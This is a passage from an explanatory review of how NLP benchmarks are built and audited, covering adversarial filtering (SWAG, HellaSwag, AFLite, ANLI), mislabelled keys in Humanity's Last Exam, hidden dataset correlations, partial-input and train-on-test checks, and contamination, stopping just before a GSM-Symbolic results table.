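BERT soon reached 86.7%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) removed information from the questions to find out how. BERT still scored 74.8% when it saw only the four endings, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words within each ending. Random guessing would score 25%. Most of the questions therefore contained traces of which endings a machine had written. The small filters had missed these traces, but BERT learned them during fine-tuning.

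A stronger filter alone would not have repaired SWAG. When the researchers repeated the filtering with BERT, BERT's accuracy on endings from SWAG's language model never fell below roughly 75%, apparently because too few of the candidate endings were convincing. When GPT, a better language model, generated the endings, BERT's accuracy fell below 30% on many splits of the data. *HellaSwag* therefore used GPT to generate endings and BERT to filter them. People scored 95.6% on the new set and BERT-Large scored 47.3%.

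*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* points out that a set selected to fool simple models may be only difficult enough to fool those models. SWAG supports this criticism, since the models used to filter it scored no better than chance, yet BERT later used cues that remained. BERT's poor result on *HellaSwag* likewise doesn't rule out cues that a later model could use.

BERT-Large was still the best model that the researchers tested on *HellaSwag*, even though they had used it as the filter. The filtering may still have affected some models more than others, since BERT's lead over an older model, ESIM with ELMo word representations, fell from about 28 points on SWAG to 14 on *HellaSwag*.

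### Removing what a model finds easy

SWAG's method needs a large supply of generated endings, so it can't filter a dataset that already exists. *WinoGrande (2019)* introduced a cheaper procedure, AFLite, that only removes items. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the adversary model on a small part of the data, then set that part aside.
2. Use the model to turn every remaining item into a list of numbers, its internal representation of the item.
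3. Split the items at random many times. On each split, train a simple classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the rest.
4. Calculate each item's predictability, which is the share of predictions for that item that were correct.
5. Remove the most predictable items above a chosen threshold, and repeat steps 3 to 5 until too few items pass the threshold or the dataset reaches its target size.

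For example, if 60 classifiers predict an item's label and 57 are right, its predictability is 57/60, or 0.95. The procedure would remove this item before one with a predictability of 0.8. Since the classifiers never predict an item they trained on, a high value means that the item's label can be predicted from other items in the dataset.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied AFLite to SNLI with three adversary models. The table gives accuracy after the tested model had trained on the same version of the data:

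| Tested on SNLI | Original | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM with ELMo | 88.7% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 53.6% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

The filter based on RoBERTa cut the training data from 550,000 items to 92,000. But RoBERTa scored 88.3% after training on 92,000 items chosen at random, so the smaller training set explains only a small part of its drop to 62.6%. The hypothesis-only model also lost more than 23 points, which means AFLite removed many items with cues in the hypothesis, although nobody had specified those cues in advance.

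The table also shows that the adversary model loses the most. When BERT replaced ESIM as the filter, BERT's score fell by 12.9 points and the other two models' scores fell by about 7.4 each. When RoBERTa replaced BERT, RoBERTa's score fell by 8.8 points, BERT's by 4.8 and ESIM's by 2.3. RoBERTa remained the best model throughout because it had started with a lead on the filtered sets. When models' scores are closer, a difference of this size can change their ranking.

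### What the choice of adversary does to rankings

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied these effects with 18 adversary models and four datasets: MNLI, SNLI and two tests of common sense. They adapted AFLite to remove only evaluation items, so filtering didn't change the training data.

Stronger adversary models generally produced harder sets for every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI evaluation set. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%. The common-sense sets became harder too, though most models stayed well above chance.

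The models' ranking changed with the adversary, especially on MNLI and SNLI. When the adversary was built from the same pretrained model as the model being tested, that model usually fell several places and never rose. The only models that kept their place were among the weakest, which had little or no room to fall.

Selecting questions that one model gets wrong is enough to make another model look much better, even if the two are equally accurate on the original questions. Suppose models A and B each get 800 of 1,000 questions right, and both get the same 120 wrong. Each model also gets 80 wrong that the other gets right. A scores 0% and B scores 40% on a test made from A's 200 errors, because B is right on 80 of those questions. A test made from B's errors reverses the scores.

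In practice the adversary's score is rarely zero, because researchers usually evaluate a separately trained copy. The copy doesn't make exactly the same errors as the adversary, but it tends to share more of them than an unrelated model does.

Chance can also change the ranking. Suppose a filtered test has 1,000 questions and two models score about 40%. If their errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If 18 models were spread over ten points, as on the most heavily filtered MNLI sets, neighbouring models would be only about 0.6 points apart on average. Phang and colleagues accept that some instability is expected when most of the remaining questions are too hard for every model, but a ranking from such a test is still a poor guide to which model is better.

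They found similar signs in ANLI. Most models trained only on SNLI and MNLI scored near chance on rounds 2 and 3, apart from the largest DeBERTa models. RoBERTa-large, the adversary, scored clearly below chance. They draw only a weak conclusion because few such datasets exist, and the 18 models they tested included only two of the adversaries used to collect them.

### Faulty questions survive selection

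A test built from the questions a model appears to get wrong also collects questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers such a question correctly appears to fail it. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions, or 3%, have a wrong key. The adversary model answers 90% of the other 970 correctly, so it fails 97 of them. If its answers never match a wrong key, it also appears to fail all 30 questions that have one. A test made from these apparent failures has 127 questions, and 30 of them, or 24%, have a wrong key.

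In general, if b is the share of faulty questions before selection and a is the adversary's accuracy on sound ones:

share of faulty questions after selection = b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − a))

The better the adversary, the worse the problem becomes:

| Adversary's accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share | Score of someone who always gives the true answer |
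|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 485 | 30 | 6% | 94% |
| 90% | 97 | 30 | 24% | 76% |
| 99% | about 10 | 30 | 76% | 24% |

The example assumes that nobody checks the questions after selection, but checking made a large difference in ANLI. In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer's label on 29.7% of all items. Other people checked these disagreements and confirmed the writer's label on only 18.3% of all items, leaving about 38% of the model's apparent errors unconfirmed. That share rose to about 51% in each of the next two rounds, which used stronger models. Some of the unconfirmed items may have been ambiguous rather than mislabelled, but accepting them all would have given the test many doubtful answers.

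After the checks, an expert annotator read 500 development items from each round and marked only 3% to 4% as ambiguous or debatable. The checks removed most of the problem, but they also make this way of collecting data more expensive.

AFLite has no such step. Phang and colleagues measured how often annotators agreed, using the five votes behind each SNLI and MNLI evaluation label. Agreement fell almost steadily as the adversary became stronger, while items that AFLite removed in its first pass had high agreement regardless of the adversary. The human scores reported by Le Bras and colleagues fit this pattern, falling from 88.1% to 77.8% with the strongest filter.

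Low agreement doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because an item can be sound but difficult, or open to two reasonable readings. Scoring a model only by the majority label treats a three-to-two vote the same as a unanimous one. For items with low agreement, Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more human judgments and testing whether a model can predict how people's answers divide.

### Humanity's Last Exam

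*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) used similar selection for a test of expert knowledge. Specialists submitted questions, and the system rejected those that leading models could answer. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions went on to human review, and 2,500 of these form the public test. Leading models scored below 10% when the test launched. The developers kept some questions that a model might occasionally get right, instead of filtering more strongly against the same models.

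In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the exam's answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes the audit, which used an AI research agent and independent experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

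According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy. In response, FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its own checks.

The developers later revised their paper to report a lower figure from their own review of a health-focused part of the test. Experts disagreed with 18% of the answers, or 25% using a counting method closer to FutureHouse's. Both reviews cover subjects in which experts often disagree, so neither gives an error rate for the whole test, which also includes mathematics and other fields.

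Ríos attributes the errors to the practice of keeping questions that models failed. This is plausible, and few mistakes would have been needed at the start. About 19% of the attempts got past the models. If every faulty question got past them, and later review removed sound and faulty questions at the same rate, an initial error rate of about 3% would have produced a rate of 18% in the final test, and about 5% would have produced 29%.

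This calculation is only an illustration. Human review probably removed some faulty questions, so the original submissions probably contained more of them. Difficult questions may also have unreliable answers for reasons unrelated to selection. An audit of the questions that developers rejected because the models answered them correctly would provide the missing comparison.

Faulty answer keys had little effect on the first results, when the models got more than nine in ten questions wrong. They matter more as scores rise. If 18% of the keys in a subject are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer will score about 82%. A model could score higher only by matching some of the wrong keys.

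### TruthfulQA and the answer options

Selecting difficult questions does not remove cues from their answer options. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. It started with questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on GPT-3 and dropped most of those the model answered correctly. It then added more questions without testing them on the model.

The test also has a multiple-choice version. In 2025 Alex Turner and colleagues found that simple rules about the answer options could score well on it, even without the question. They work because the true option often differs in form or content from the false ones, which tend to resemble each other. When the questions were selected, GPT-3 answered them in its own words, so its failures couldn't have revealed this.

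TruthfulQA responded with a version that offers one true and one false option, so no option is the odd one out. It also reports that most models score about the same on the old and new versions. This suggests that the models' earlier scores depended little on the cue, although a model trained on the old options could have learned to use it.

### The case for and against adversarial collection

The strongest practical reason to involve a model in building a test is that ordinary tests become too easy. ANLI's design lets researchers add another round whenever models catch up. In 2021, most of the models that Phang and colleagues tried still scored near chance on its later rounds, at least without ANLI training data. But SWAG shows that building a test against a model doesn't guarantee that the test will stay difficult. *HellaSwag* concludes that tests should develop along with the models they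 measure.

Writers can also find failures that no researcher had thought to test. Nie and colleagues gave their crowdworkers no list of shortcuts, and the confirmed failures included idioms, wordplay, and inferences that need outside knowledge or additional facts. At least half of the items the expert annotator read in each round needed such knowledge or facts. HANS could not have revealed these failures because it uses fixed constructions.

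Adversarial data can also improve a model's training. Adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training data didn't noticeably lower its accuracy on SNLI or MNLI. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 182,000 SNLI items that a milder AFLite filter had kept. This model scored 46.3% on the non-entailed subsequence items in HANS, compared with 28.2% for a copy trained on the full dataset and 19.6% for one trained on a random sample of the same size as the filtered set. But they reported no HANS scores for entailed items, where accuracy may have fallen.

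Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What will it take to fix benchmarking in natural language understanding?*, object that collecting test items this way can reduce the test's coverage, because a model's failures are not a representative sample of the task. If the targeted model already handles some part of the task well, few items about that part will enter the test, even if it is essential. A later model could lack this ability and lose few points.

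ANLI's contents changed with the model it was built to defeat. Of the items the expert annotator read, 38% in the first round involved numbers or quantities, compared with fewer than 20% in the third. The third round also drew on new kinds of text, such as news and fiction, so the stronger model may not be the only cause. Either way, the share of numerical items doesn't show how important numbers are to inference in general.

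Phang and colleagues cite two works, one of them a large randomised study of question answering by Kaushik and colleagues (2021), for the finding that training on adversarially collected data helps models on other adversarial sets but makes them worse on data from other sources. They also cite work in which training on many successive rounds gave better results. These findings suggest that learning to answer adversarial items is partly a separate skill from doing the task on ordinary text, though they don't directly show that adversarial test sets are invalid.

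Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models on an adversarial set and not judging the set's difficulty by the adversary's own score. They also suggest selecting items with several adversaries, which may reduce the disadvantage to any one of them. This would take more resources, and it would not resolve disputed labels, because filtering favoured items with low annotator agreement whichever adversary they used.

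## Why are a test set's own correlations hard to detect?

Researchers often take lower performance on a test set built to expose a shortcut as a sign of bias. Serrano and colleagues warn that such sets "very likely still contain (undetected) biases of their own". They argue that language is complicated and the features of a text are highly intertwined, so they expect this of any test set. Their objection applies whether a set's makers write templates, edit real items or select the items a model gets wrong.

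Suppose a test-maker wants to change only whether a sentence is negated. Changing "The lawyer danced" to "The lawyer did not dance" also makes the sentence longer, adds "did" and replaces "danced" with "dance". If most of the negated sentences have the same label, that label will also be correlated with longer sentences and the word "did".

This argument rests on the nature of language, not on a measurement. Serrano and colleagues cite HANS as an example of a new test set, but they didn't search it for hidden correlations, and their own measurements come from ordinary datasets. The argument also doesn't establish how strong the hidden correlations are or whether they would raise or lower a model's score.

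### Patterns that no single item shows

Reading items one by one does little to reveal these correlations. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* points out that an artifact is visible only across a whole dataset, while people reason about one example at a time. An annotator who sees "A man is sleeping" next to a premise about a man playing football will correctly label it a contradiction. The item itself has no flaw, and "sleeping" is a cue only because many other contradictions also use the word.

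Researchers often look for such patterns with a partial-input baseline, a model that sees only part of each item. A high score reveals a cue in that part, but a low score doesn't rule out cues that depend on both parts. To demonstrate this, the same paper hides each label of SNLI in two code words, one added to the premise and one to the hypothesis:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
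|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **Premise has E** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every code word appears once with each label, so one code word alone gives no information about the answer. A model that sees both code words can get every item right without understanding either sentence. In an extreme version, the items consist of nothing but the nine combinations of code words. A model that reads only the premise or only the hypothesis can't beat chance on these items, but a model that reads both can score 100%.

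The real SNLI has a weaker pattern of this kind. A BERT-based model scored 70.10% when given only the hypothesis, 74.6% when also given the last noun of the premise, and 88.28% when given both full sentences. The noun therefore recovered about 15% of the items the hypothesis-only model got wrong (4.5 of 29.9 points).

In one of these items, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the noun is "camera". The hypothesis-only model answered "entailment", but the model that also saw the noun correctly answered "contradiction". One of the training items most similar to this one pairs "a boy is crying" with a premise about a boy who smiles at the camera, so the model that saw the noun may have learned that people near a camera are usually smiling.

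The added noun can sometimes help a human reader, although the paper treats it as useless. In another item, the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is about a boy playing with toys. A train can be a toy, so some of the gain may come from the meaning of the words.

### One sentence is still often enough

Partial-input baselines can miss cues, but they still find many. In *PECO*, Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested ten NLI datasets, several of them built after the discovery of hypothesis-only cues in 2018. For each dataset, they trained one model on both sentences and another on a single sentence. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the datasets. Where they tested each sentence separately, the table gives the higher of the two single-sentence scores.

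| Dataset | How people made it | Most frequent label | One sentence | Both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowdworkers wrote hypotheses for captions | 33.8 | 71.6 | 90.6 |
| OCNLI | Annotators wrote hypotheses in Chinese | 36.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| ANLI | Crowdworkers wrote items to mislead a model | 33.5 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| CAugNLI | People edited existing items to change the label | 33.9 | 41.9 | 84.7 |
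| Filtered SNLI | Wu and colleagues filtered real and generated items | 35.5 | 65.3 | 95.6 |
| Filtered MNLI | The same method | 36.2 | 57.1 | 96.9 |

Wu and colleagues used a hypothesis-only model's predictions as one of the filters for their two filtered datasets, yet a new hypothesis-only model still scored 65.3% on the filtered SNLI, only about six points less than on the original. CAugNLI did much better: a model that saw only one sentence of each pair scored just eight points above always guessing the most frequent label. Editing probably helped because much of the same wording then appears with more than one label.

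As with the earlier hypothesis-only results, these scores don't show that a model with access to both sentences relies on the same cues.

### Testing every word

Instead of guessing at cues, researchers can have a program check every word in a dataset. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a test for this based on the z statistic that Wu and colleagues later used as a filter. Suppose a dataset has two equally frequent labels, and a word appears in 100 items, 65 of which have the same label. If the word gave no information, the expected share would be 50%, so:

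z = (0.65 − 0.50) / √(0.50 × 0.50 / 100) = 0.15 / 0.05 = 3

By chance, about one word in 740 would have a z of at least 3 for a given label. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so about 38 would reach that threshold by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided their 1% significance level by 28,000, which raises the required z to about 5.

Many words still passed, including common ones such as "for" and "to", which appear more often with the neutral label, and "there" and "near", which appear more often with entailment. Earlier searches missed these weaker correlations because they looked for words that almost always come with one label.

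The weaker correlations can still influence a model. Gardner and colleagues gave ALBERT, a pretrained model fine-tuned on SNLI, single words as its entire input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. ALBERT's average probability for the label was between 7.9 and 14.7 points higher for the high-z words. They note that such inputs are very unnatural, so the model may treat the words differently in a sentence.

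Testing combinations of words is much harder. A vocabulary of 1,000 words has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 possible pairs. At a 1% significance level, about 5,000 pairs would appear linked to a label by chance, even if none had a real link.

A stricter threshold removes most of these false alarms but also hides real cues. Suppose a word appears in ten items of a three-label dataset, all of them contradictions. This would happen by chance with probability (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. The threshold for SNLI's vocabulary is 1 in 2.8 million, so the word would not meet it despite predicting its label perfectly, and would need to appear in at least 14 items to do so. This is a serious problem for small challenge sets, where most words and nearly all combinations are rare.

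A larger dataset makes the same correlation easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues model a writer who thinks of an item at random but, if it pairs a certain word with an unexpected label, discards it with probability r and starts again. With two equally likely labels, the share of the word's items that end up with the expected label is:

share = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.1, the share is about 52.6%. With that same bias, the expected z is about 0.5 if the word appears in 100 items and about 5.3 if it appears in 10,000. A small test set that passes this check may therefore be no less biased than a large one that fails it.

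### Fixing words can disturb pairs of words

When researchers find a correlation, they can try to balance the data so that the feature appears equally often with each label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, use four short reviews to show what this leaves behind:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
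| not bad | positive |

Suppose a sentiment test set labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "not good" and "very bad" as negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word helps predict the answer. But a model could memorise the four word pairs without learning what "not" does. It would then probably label "not very good" as positive, because the phrase contains "very good".

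Serrano and colleagues found a similar effect in real data when they reweighted training items to balance the labels of thousands of words. They measured how far the average label share was from its expected value, so 0.057 means 5.7 percentage points. They then checked 200 random pairs of adjacent words in each dataset. QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question, and QQP is the Quora Question Pairs dataset.

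| Dataset | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

Single words became more balanced in all three datasets, while pairs became less balanced. The change for pairs was large in SNLI but very small in QQP. On MNLI the method failed even for single words, whose imbalance rose from 0.022 to 0.084.

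These are the best measurements supporting the claim that features are intertwined. They come from training data, but balancing a challenge set word by word could cause the same problem. The measurements don't show that this happened in any particular challenge set.

### A test that tolerates biased data

If no test set can be free of correlations, researchers need a way to detect models' shortcuts even with imperfect data. Serrano and colleagues' permutation test is meant to do this by comparing a model's accuracy on items where a word has its usual label and on items where it doesn't.

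Suppose a word appears in 100 test items, 90 with its usual label and 10 with another. A model that ignores the word might get 81 of the 90 and 9 of the 10 right, which is 90% of each group. A model that always predicts the word's usual label gets all of the 90 right and none of the 10. Both models score 90% overall, even though their accuracy on each group differs.

If the second model's ten errors fell at random, the chance of all ten landing on the ten unusual items would be about 1 in 17 trillion. The unequal group sizes don't distort this result, because they stay fixed in every random arrangement of the errors.

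Serrano and colleagues pool the items for all the chosen words to avoid testing each word separately. An item can belong to both groups if it contains two words that are associated with different labels.

The test has several limits:

- It covers only the features that researchers choose. A model could pass the test for single words and still rely on pairs.
- It needs items with unusual labels. In HANS, each sentence pattern has only one label, so the test can't be applied to the patterns.
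- A small p-value doesn't show how much the model relies on a feature, and can also reflect harder items or bad labels.
- The calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to guess any label, which Serrano and colleagues say is only approximately true for their data.

The QNLI results also show that a correlation in the data doesn't affect every model equally. Three RoBERTa models had p-values of 0.0057, 0.024 and 0.053, which is mixed evidence of a shortcut. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a p-value of 3.1 × 10⁻⁶¹ when Serrano and colleagues trained it from scratch on the same dataset.

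### When a hidden cue changes a score

A model can't learn a correlation from a set used only for testing. The correlation affects the score only if the model already responds to the correlated cue, usually because it learned to from other data.

Take a challenge set with 100 entailed and 100 non-entailed items, and a model that answers "entailed" unless it sees a certain word. Its score depends entirely on where that word appears:

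| Items containing the word | Entailed items correct | Non-entailed items correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 60 non-entailed items | 100 | 60 | 80% |
| 60 entailed items | 40 | 0 | 20% |
| 30 items of each kind | 70 | 30 | 50% |

The model has no more skill at 80% than at 20%. But a model that ignores the word would get the same score in every row, no matter how strongly the word predicted the label.

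In the earlier cases, a test set's correlation sometimes raised models' scores and sometimes didn't. Models trained only on MNLI hadn't learned to use the position of phrases such as "more than", so this cue didn't help them on the numerical reasoning stress test. In McCoy and Linzen's pilot study, however, the networks already associated negation with a label other than entailment, so negation words in some premises made them look slightly better than they were.

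A hidden cue can explain BERT's failures on HANS only if BERT learned to associate that cue with entailment. Short hypotheses might be such a cue, since entailed hypotheses in SNLI tend to be short. This explanation is therefore much stronger when someone can name a cue that appears in the test and show that the model treats it as a sign of entailment.

Gardner and colleagues suggest making training and test data in different ways, to reduce correlations between features of the training data and labels in the test. HANS partly does this, because its items come from templates, while crowdworkers wrote MNLI's hypotheses. But the benefit is harder to judge for a large language model when its developer doesn't disclose the training data.

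### Should every correlation be removed?

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single simple feature and a label is spurious. Even the word "amazing" shouldn't predict a positive review by itself, because a writer can negate it or use it sarcastically. They accept that the word is useful for classifying real reviews, but say that a test of language understanding needs to control for it.

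Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, disagrees that all such correlations have the same status. Suppose most reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 80% of pizza reviews are positive. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review wouldn't change whether it is positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" often would. Both "pizza" and "amazing" predict the label, but only "amazing" helps determine it. The pizza correlation is also less reliable, because another group of reviewers might prefer sushi.

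Eisenstein also shows how many conditions would have to hold to remove every correlation. In his simplified reviews, each sentence has one of two foods, a verb phrase that may be negated, and a description. Each part would be uncorrelated with the label only if reviewers liked both foods equally and used negation in exactly half of the positive reviews and exactly half of the negative ones. A more realistic grammar would add many more conditions. He concludes that researchers need knowledge of the task to decide which correlations are harmful. For example, the names of a film's actors shouldn't determine whether a review is positive.

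A high z in the z test can therefore point to a suspicious feature, but it can't show that a model would be wrong to use it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly argues that the correct label depends on some features that researchers call spurious. If so, it would be a mistake to require that those features predict nothing, or that a model's answer stay the same when they change.

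Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that removing all correlations is practical or desirable. Balancing single words leaves correlations in word pairs, but a model can't learn anything from data in which every combination of words is balanced. They don't know whether there is a useful point in between. They also argue that people need default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy, even though these are sometimes wrong. Removing such patterns from a training set could prevent a model from learning common sense. They still consider balancing useful for reducing some correlations.

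Their concern about lost knowledge applies mainly to training data, because a test can include people who dislike their gifts without making a model forget that most people enjoy them. The practical limit applies to tests too. If a test has correct answers, something in each item must determine them, so some combination of features will always predict the label. The test's makers can only try to ensure that no easier combination works as well as the intended skill.

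### Training on the test set to find its cues

One recent approach is to search for cues by training a model on the test itself. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, apply this to questions about images and videos. They use Qwen2-7B, a language model that sees the text of the questions but no pictures:

1. Split the test questions at random into five parts.
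2. Train the model on the text and correct answers of four parts.
3. Measure its score on the fifth part.
4. Repeat until each part has served once as the held-out part.

The table compares the model's score before and after it trains on the other questions. The model never trains on the question it is answering, so a higher score after training means that the other questions contain information about the answer. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability that the model gives to the correct option.

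| Test | Without training | After training on the other parts |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench (questions about images) | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| VideoMME (questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMStar (questions chosen to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 34.2 | 33.6 |

The largest gains came on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which use question templates. Some of their cues are easy to find by counting answers. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer, books are the correct answer in 60 of the 64 questions that offer them, and a bookcase is correct in none of the 42 that offer it.

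MMMU shows why a model's score before training on the test matters. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, but training Qwen2-7B on the test raised its score only slightly. Brown and colleagues conclude that success without the images mostly reflects knowledge from pretraining, not patterns in the test.

A model can learn a test's patterns without access to the test. Training a video model on 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates raised its score with video by 20.4 points, from 36.7 to 57.1, and its score without video by 18.8 points. The new questions came from different scenes but contained the same patterns, because the same process had produced them.

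Brown and colleagues then used hand-written rules to remove 54% of VSI-Bench's questions. This lowered the trained model's score without video from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with video from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap between the two scores grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing the same share of questions at random left it unchanged on average. Brown and colleagues didn't repeat the search on the remaining questions, and they warn that removing items can create new patterns.

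This method finds what a model could learn from a test, which may be more than any evaluated model uses. It can also miss cues that a stronger model might find, and a model that isn't shown the pictures can't detect a cue that depends on the picture and text together. The result also varies with the scoring method. On MMMU, ordinary accuracy rose by 5.4 points after training, although the average probability of the correct option fell slightly.

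### Answering without the question

Multiple-choice tests allow a similar check, in which a model sees the answer options but not the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to choose the correct answer from the options alone. If a test had no separate training data, they trained on half of its items and tested on the other half.

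| Test | Random guessing | Trained on options only |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

The same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when the researchers prompted it without this training, so the training uncovered many cues that a simple prompt would have missed.

GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag questions that other researchers selected to reduce HellaSwag's known problems. Models prompted with only the answer options do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, so the repair seems to have worked by that measure. But a model trained on the options does better on GoldenSwag, so which test appears to have the stronger cues depends on the check used.

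When a model picks the right answer without seeing the question, the options don't always contain a superficial cue. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 large language models only the options, and all of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers then read 180 explanations that three of the models had written while answering.

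Some explanations did use superficial cues, such as 1.5 being the "messiest" number. Many others involved recalling facts, ruling out false statements or trying to work out the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real ARC question 83% of the time if it chose the right answer, but only 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

Working out a question from its answers can require much of the knowledge the test is meant to measure. But the models' explanations are only partial evidence, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The models may also have seen the questions in training, although none of their guesses matched an original question word for word.

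*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to audit 12 multiple-choice tests. Its program marks a question as having a shortcut only if models choose the correct option without seeing the question, and the question they guess doesn't match the real one. Another language model judges whether the two questions match. With GPT-5 as the judge, the program's labels matched those of human annotators on 82% of the items. Labeling every item as having no shortcut would have matched on 64%.

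The audit also found that repairs had introduced new faults. MMLU-Pro made MMLU harder by adding wrong options written by a language model, which lowered models' scores. But some of the new options were implausible, so a model could rule them out without knowing the answer. Some questions also ended up with more than one correct answer, so a model could be marked wrong for a correct choice.

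## What do such sets show about present language models?

McCoy and colleagues could predict the overlap shortcut before testing a model because they could count the MNLI items that supported or contradicted it. Researchers usually can't do this for present language models. Developers train them on vast amounts of text, often without publishing it, and users describe a task in a prompt instead of training the model on labelled examples. When such a model fails on a challenge set, researchers have to infer the shortcut from its answers.

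### Tests that may be in the training text

HANS has been public since 2019, so web text used to train a language model may include its items together with their labels. This overlap, called contamination, can distort results in opposite directions, depending on which test the training data includes.

If a model's training data included the challenge set, its score on that set may be too high and hide a shortcut. Training BERT on HANS-like items, for example, gave it nearly perfect scores on HANS. If a model's training data included only the ordinary test, the gap between its scores on the ordinary test and the challenge set will be too large. Suppose a model can solve 80% of new questions and has memorised the answers to 20 of the 100 questions in an ordinary test. It will get those 20 right and 64 of the other 80, for a score of 84%. On reworded versions that it hasn't memorised, it will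 score 80%. The four-point gap comes from memorisation and is not evidence of how the model solves new questions.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible sign of contamination in AIME, an American school mathematics competition. People scored higher on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, which suggests that the newer questions were slightly easier. Language models scored lower on the newer questions, perhaps because their training data included some of the older ones.

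### HANS and Adversarial NLI with prompted models

*When Does Meaning Backfire?* reports that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS, but that score is an average over both labels, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o shares BERT's preference for "entailment". HANS had been public for five years when GPT-4o came out in 2024, so the score may also reflect contamination. It is a result for one 2024 model and may not represent the models of 2026.

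Adversarial NLI (ANLI), which crowdworkers wrote to defeat BERT and RoBERTa, is also still in use. *Commonsense on Demand* (2025) uses 2,000 of its items to test whether prompted models can supply the background facts an inference needs.

Word overlap still correlates with accuracy in at least one newer test. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) compares models on several NLI datasets that contain metaphors. It measures overlap by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one sentence into the other. Models tended to do better when the two sentences were similar and short. HANS tests a different pattern, and short sentences may simply be easier to understand.

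### School maths problems with new names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) presents a more recent challenge set, in mathematics. The researchers suspected that language models reproduce solutions resembling ones in their training data instead of working problems out. They started from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school maths problems that need only basic arithmetic. If a model had learned particular problems, changing their details should lower its score.

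GSM-Symbolic turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with slots for names and numbers, and set conditions on what can fill them, such as requiring the answer to be a whole number. Each template produced 50 versions of its question, or 5,000 in all. The researchers checked ten versions per template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. The 25 models received eight solved examples in the prompt and then had to work through each question step by step.

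Mirzadeh and colleagues also made harder versions with extra clauses that affect the answer. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call when the rate drops after ten minutes. A harder version adds another drop after 25 minutes, and the hardest also adds a discount for large bills. A separate set, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that does not affect the answer.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models:

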